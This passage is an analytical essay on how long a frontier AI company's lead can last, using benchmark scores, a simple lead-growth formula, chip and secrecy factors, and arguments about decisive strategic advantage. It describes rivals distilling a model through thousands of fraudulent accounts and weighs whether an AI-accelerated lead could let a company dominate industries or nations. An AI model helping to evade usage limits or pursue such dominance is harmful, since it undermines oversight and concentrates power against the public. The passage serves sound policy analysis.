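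Many of these leads were too small to be certain. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the likely range for each score was more than 6 points wide. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September data, while an earlier Epoch table put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Scores change because Epoch recalculates all of them whenever it adds results. A range of 6 points is about five months of progress at the recent pace, so the index can show that the top companies are within a few months of one another, but often not which is first.

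Other ways of judging which company leads can give different answers. Quartz reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company's chance of having the best model fell from 75 to 14 per cent in prediction markets within an hour. On the ECI, however, GPT-5 was the best model at the time, and OpenAI stayed in the lead for three more months.

### How far behind the free models are

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, which by the rough rule above means the open models could handle tasks about a third as long as the closed models could. In a similar comparison seven months earlier, the average lag was three months.

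The figures in months and points don't match exactly. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, not four. The best score rises in jumps, so the time since a closed model first passed a given score can differ a good deal from what the average pace implies. Four months probably also understates the open models' lag a little, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily to the tests, according to Epoch AI.

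The lag has not obviously grown since. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. The first closed model to score higher, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out a little over four months earlier. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

A company that is four months ahead of a free substitute can charge a high price for its newest model, but only briefly, and it can't withhold last year's abilities from anyone. The short lead also limits safety measures, because if the company decides an ability is too dangerous to release, someone else may make it available to everyone a few months later.

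### How rivals learn what the leader knows

Rivals learn some of what a company knows because the company publishes it, as Google did with the transformer. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave, as when several of GPT-3's builders left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Rivals can also learn from a product without help from the company that made it.

Distillation can help a company catch up with a leader. The company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this to Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a heavy user might reach. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot check its count. Arbel and Tokson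 also point out that DeepSeek's V3 model often calls itself ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and V3 could have learned this from that text.

Distillation can bring a follower's model close to the one it copies, but is unlikely to make it better. Followers can also distill only what the leader sells. OpenAI hides most of the reasoning its models produce before they answer, partly so that rivals can't train on it.

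Hiding its method did not protect OpenAI's lead with o1 for long. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, and said little about its training. The release confirmed researchers' long-held suspicion that this approach could work. About four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. It scored 139.7 on the ECI, above the preview's 135.8 but below the 142.7 of the full o1, which OpenAI had released a month before R1. Once a company knows that a method works, it can put its best people and its chips on it without fear of wasting them, and any company that sells a product reveals at least that its method works.

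Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies do not leak like this. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Its lead has lasted years because it depends on factories, suppliers and skills that engineers learn only by doing the work. Stealth aircraft are similar. By contrast, much of an AI model's design fits in a paper or in the heads of a few dozen people. The model itself is a file, so a spy who copied it would need only the computers to run it.

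### A simple model of a lead

Suppose a company starts *L* months ahead of its rivals and its research moves *s* times as fast as theirs. After *t* months the rivals have made *t* months of progress and the leader has made *st*, so

lead after *t* months = *L* + (*s* − 1)*t*

A company that starts three months ahead and works twice as fast has a lead after a year of

3 + (2 − 1) × 12 = 15 months

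The unit is a month of the rivals' progress, so the rivals would need 15 months at their own speed to get where the leader is now. Starting from three months, other speeds give very different results:

| Leader's speed relative to rivals (*s*) | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 months behind |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 27 |

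After a year or two, how fast each company works matters much more than the size of the starting lead. A company that starts three months behind but works twice as fast will catch up in three months and then move ahead.

The formula leaves out copying, which helps a rival more the further behind it is, because there is more for it to copy. To include it, suppose that each month rivals recover a fraction *c* of the gap simply by learning from the leader:

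next month's lead = this month's lead + (*s* − 1) − *c* × this month's lead

The lead then stops growing when the two effects balance, at (*s* − 1) ÷ *c*. If rivals recover a quarter of the gap each month, a leader who works twice as fast ends up four months ahead. If they recover only a twentieth, its lead is almost 11 months after a year and keeps growing towards 20. These values of *c* are invented, but the calculation shows that a company could do research much faster than everyone else and still have a short lead if its methods keep leaking.

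### Chips, and models that never go on sale

A company with more chips could do research faster. If 1 per cent more spending speeds up progress by 0.4 per cent, as assumed above for ChatGPT, a company with twice its rivals' computing power would work 2^0.4, or about 1.3, times as fast. A three-month lead would then grow to about seven months in a year if nothing leaked. To work twice as fast, the company would need almost six times as many chips as its rivals. No leading American developer is known to have such an advantage over the others. Chinese companies face a larger gap because the US government restricts which chips they can buy.

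Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips used to train AI, is better placed than any AI developer to control a bottleneck. When chips are scarce, its choice of whom to supply first can give one customer a lead of months. But Nvidia has little reason to help one developer dominate. A dominant developer could negotiate lower prices or design its own chips, whereas several rivals bid against one another. Nvidia has also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can use other chips too. Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's.

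Arbel and Tokson expect electricity to become a limit as well, and think this favours China. In 2024 China added several times as much generating capacity as the United States did. The addition was roughly a third of total American capacity, though Arbel and Tokson mistakenly write that it was more than the entire American grid has.

A company could also lengthen its lead by keeping its best model to itself. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and they may not know it exists. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so its lead in 2023 was longer than the release dates suggest. Public measures can miss such leads. Epoch AI's September table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave to selected partners before any public release. Anthropic said the model could find security flaws in software without human help.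 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws that June, more than 3.5 times the record before Mythos.

A company earns no revenue from a model it doesn't release. The leading companies buy chips with money from sales and from investors who expect sales, so secrecy lowers *c* but also lowers *s* somewhat. Secrecy makes the most sense for a company whose AI is more valuable for doing research than as a product, but for now the companies still sell most of what they build.

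### How much faster the leader really is

The case for a long lead rests mostly on AI speeding up the work of improving AI. If AI systems take over a fraction *f* of the research and do it in no time at all, while people do the rest as before, the research speeds up by

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

Handing a quarter of the work to an AI assistant would make the work go 1.33 times as fast, and handing over half would make it go twice as fast. The true gain would be smaller because experiments designed by AI still have to wait for chips. The gain adds to a company's lead only if rivals cannot buy or build a similar assistant.

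The strongest published evidence for a speed-up is METR's conclusion in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because *s* compares a company with its rivals rather than with its own past, this doesn't mean that *s* = 2. If OpenAI and Google also doubled their speed, *s* is still 1.

Epoch's scores allow a rough comparison between companies. From early August 2025 to June 2026, the best score of any released Anthropic model rose by 18 points, OpenAI's by 12 and Google's by 9, so Anthropic's models improved about 1.5 times as fast as OpenAI's and twice as fast as Google's. But Anthropic started that period more than 5 points behind OpenAI, and followers can copy leaders. The two companies were level when Claude 3 Opus was released, and both improved by about 36 points between then and the release of Claude Fable 5 more than two years later,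 so *s* over that longer period was almost exactly 1.

These figures cover only released models, and the margins of error are so wide that a difference of a few points means little. The figures also combine the effects of research speed and copying. If Anthropic's research had become much faster than its rivals' only in the summer of 2026, the scores up to June would not show it. The best score across all companies had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, with no sign that progress was speeding up further.

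Researchers' reports of how much AI helps them are a poor guide to *s*. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19 per cent figure is out of date. But people still find it hard to tell how much time a tool has saved them, and companies that sell AI benefit from high estimates.

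### Whether a lead could become permanent

Cotra's argument that a company might overpower nations depends on a lead of a few months mattering more as AI research accelerates. If a company is three months ahead and AI ability, by some useful measure, doubles every year, its systems are about 1.2 times as good as its rivals'. If ability instead doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as good.

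In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, in which someone's technology and other strengths are enough for "complete world domination". A LessWrong post by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that some possible AI system would give its owner such an advantage, and the second is that a particular country, in this case the United States, could build it soon enough to justify the effort. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

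Mateusz doubts the second because great superiority has often failed to deliver control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and did not get the governments it wanted. The people of North Sentinel Island have stone-age technology and have still driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. The island is a poor example, as Mateusz partly admits, because nobody had much to gain by forcing contact. The wars are better examples, but the United States cared about casualties and public opinion. A government or company that cared less might get further with the same advantage.

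The post is about states, and a company would face a further obstacle. It would have to reach a decisive advantage while a government could seize its staff, computers and bank accounts. By the rough rule above, a 15-month lead amounts to about 17 points on the ECI, or AI systems that can handle tasks about 11 times as long as anyone else's can. That would be worth a fortune in most industries and would give the company a great deal to bargain with, but it is far from clear that it would be enough to defeat an army.

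The AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a threshold that suits companies better. He calls a firm a fully general tech company if it could become a world leader in almost any industry with about a year's effort, once its board and chief executive decided to. A company that chose not to use this ability, perhaps to avoid regulators, would still qualify. In 2022 he predicted that the first such company would appear between 2027 and 2033, and thought this could happen before anyone built AI with the full range of human abilities. He saw its arrival as a good time for the public and governments to apply pressure, since a company's choices are easier to influence than an AI system's.

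Critch's year is a useful yardstick for a lead. If a company reached this threshold four months before its rivals, several of them would reach it while the company was still entering its first new industry, and they would compete for the other industries. If it was 15 months ahead, it could finish taking over one industry before any rival could start. All the leads that Epoch has measured since 2024 are shorter than a year.

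There is also reason to doubt that faster research would turn a lead of months into one of years. If a company's sixth model helps to build its seventh, and the seventh helps to build the eighth, a rival that gets access to the eighth can use it to build a ninth. The rival avoids the cost of developing the sixth and seventh and might even move ahead. Selling the model therefore gives rivals much of the same speed-up, which moves *s* in the formula back towards 1.

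The leader can respond by selling only weaker models, limiting how much any customer can use, or forbidding customers to build competing systems. A ban is hard to enforce against someone who uses thousands of false accounts, and none of these measures helps if a rival steals the model file. A rival also needs enough chips to train the next model, so only a handful of rich companies and states can catch up this way. Arbel and Tokson add that each new gain in AI has tended to cost more than the last, in which case rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.
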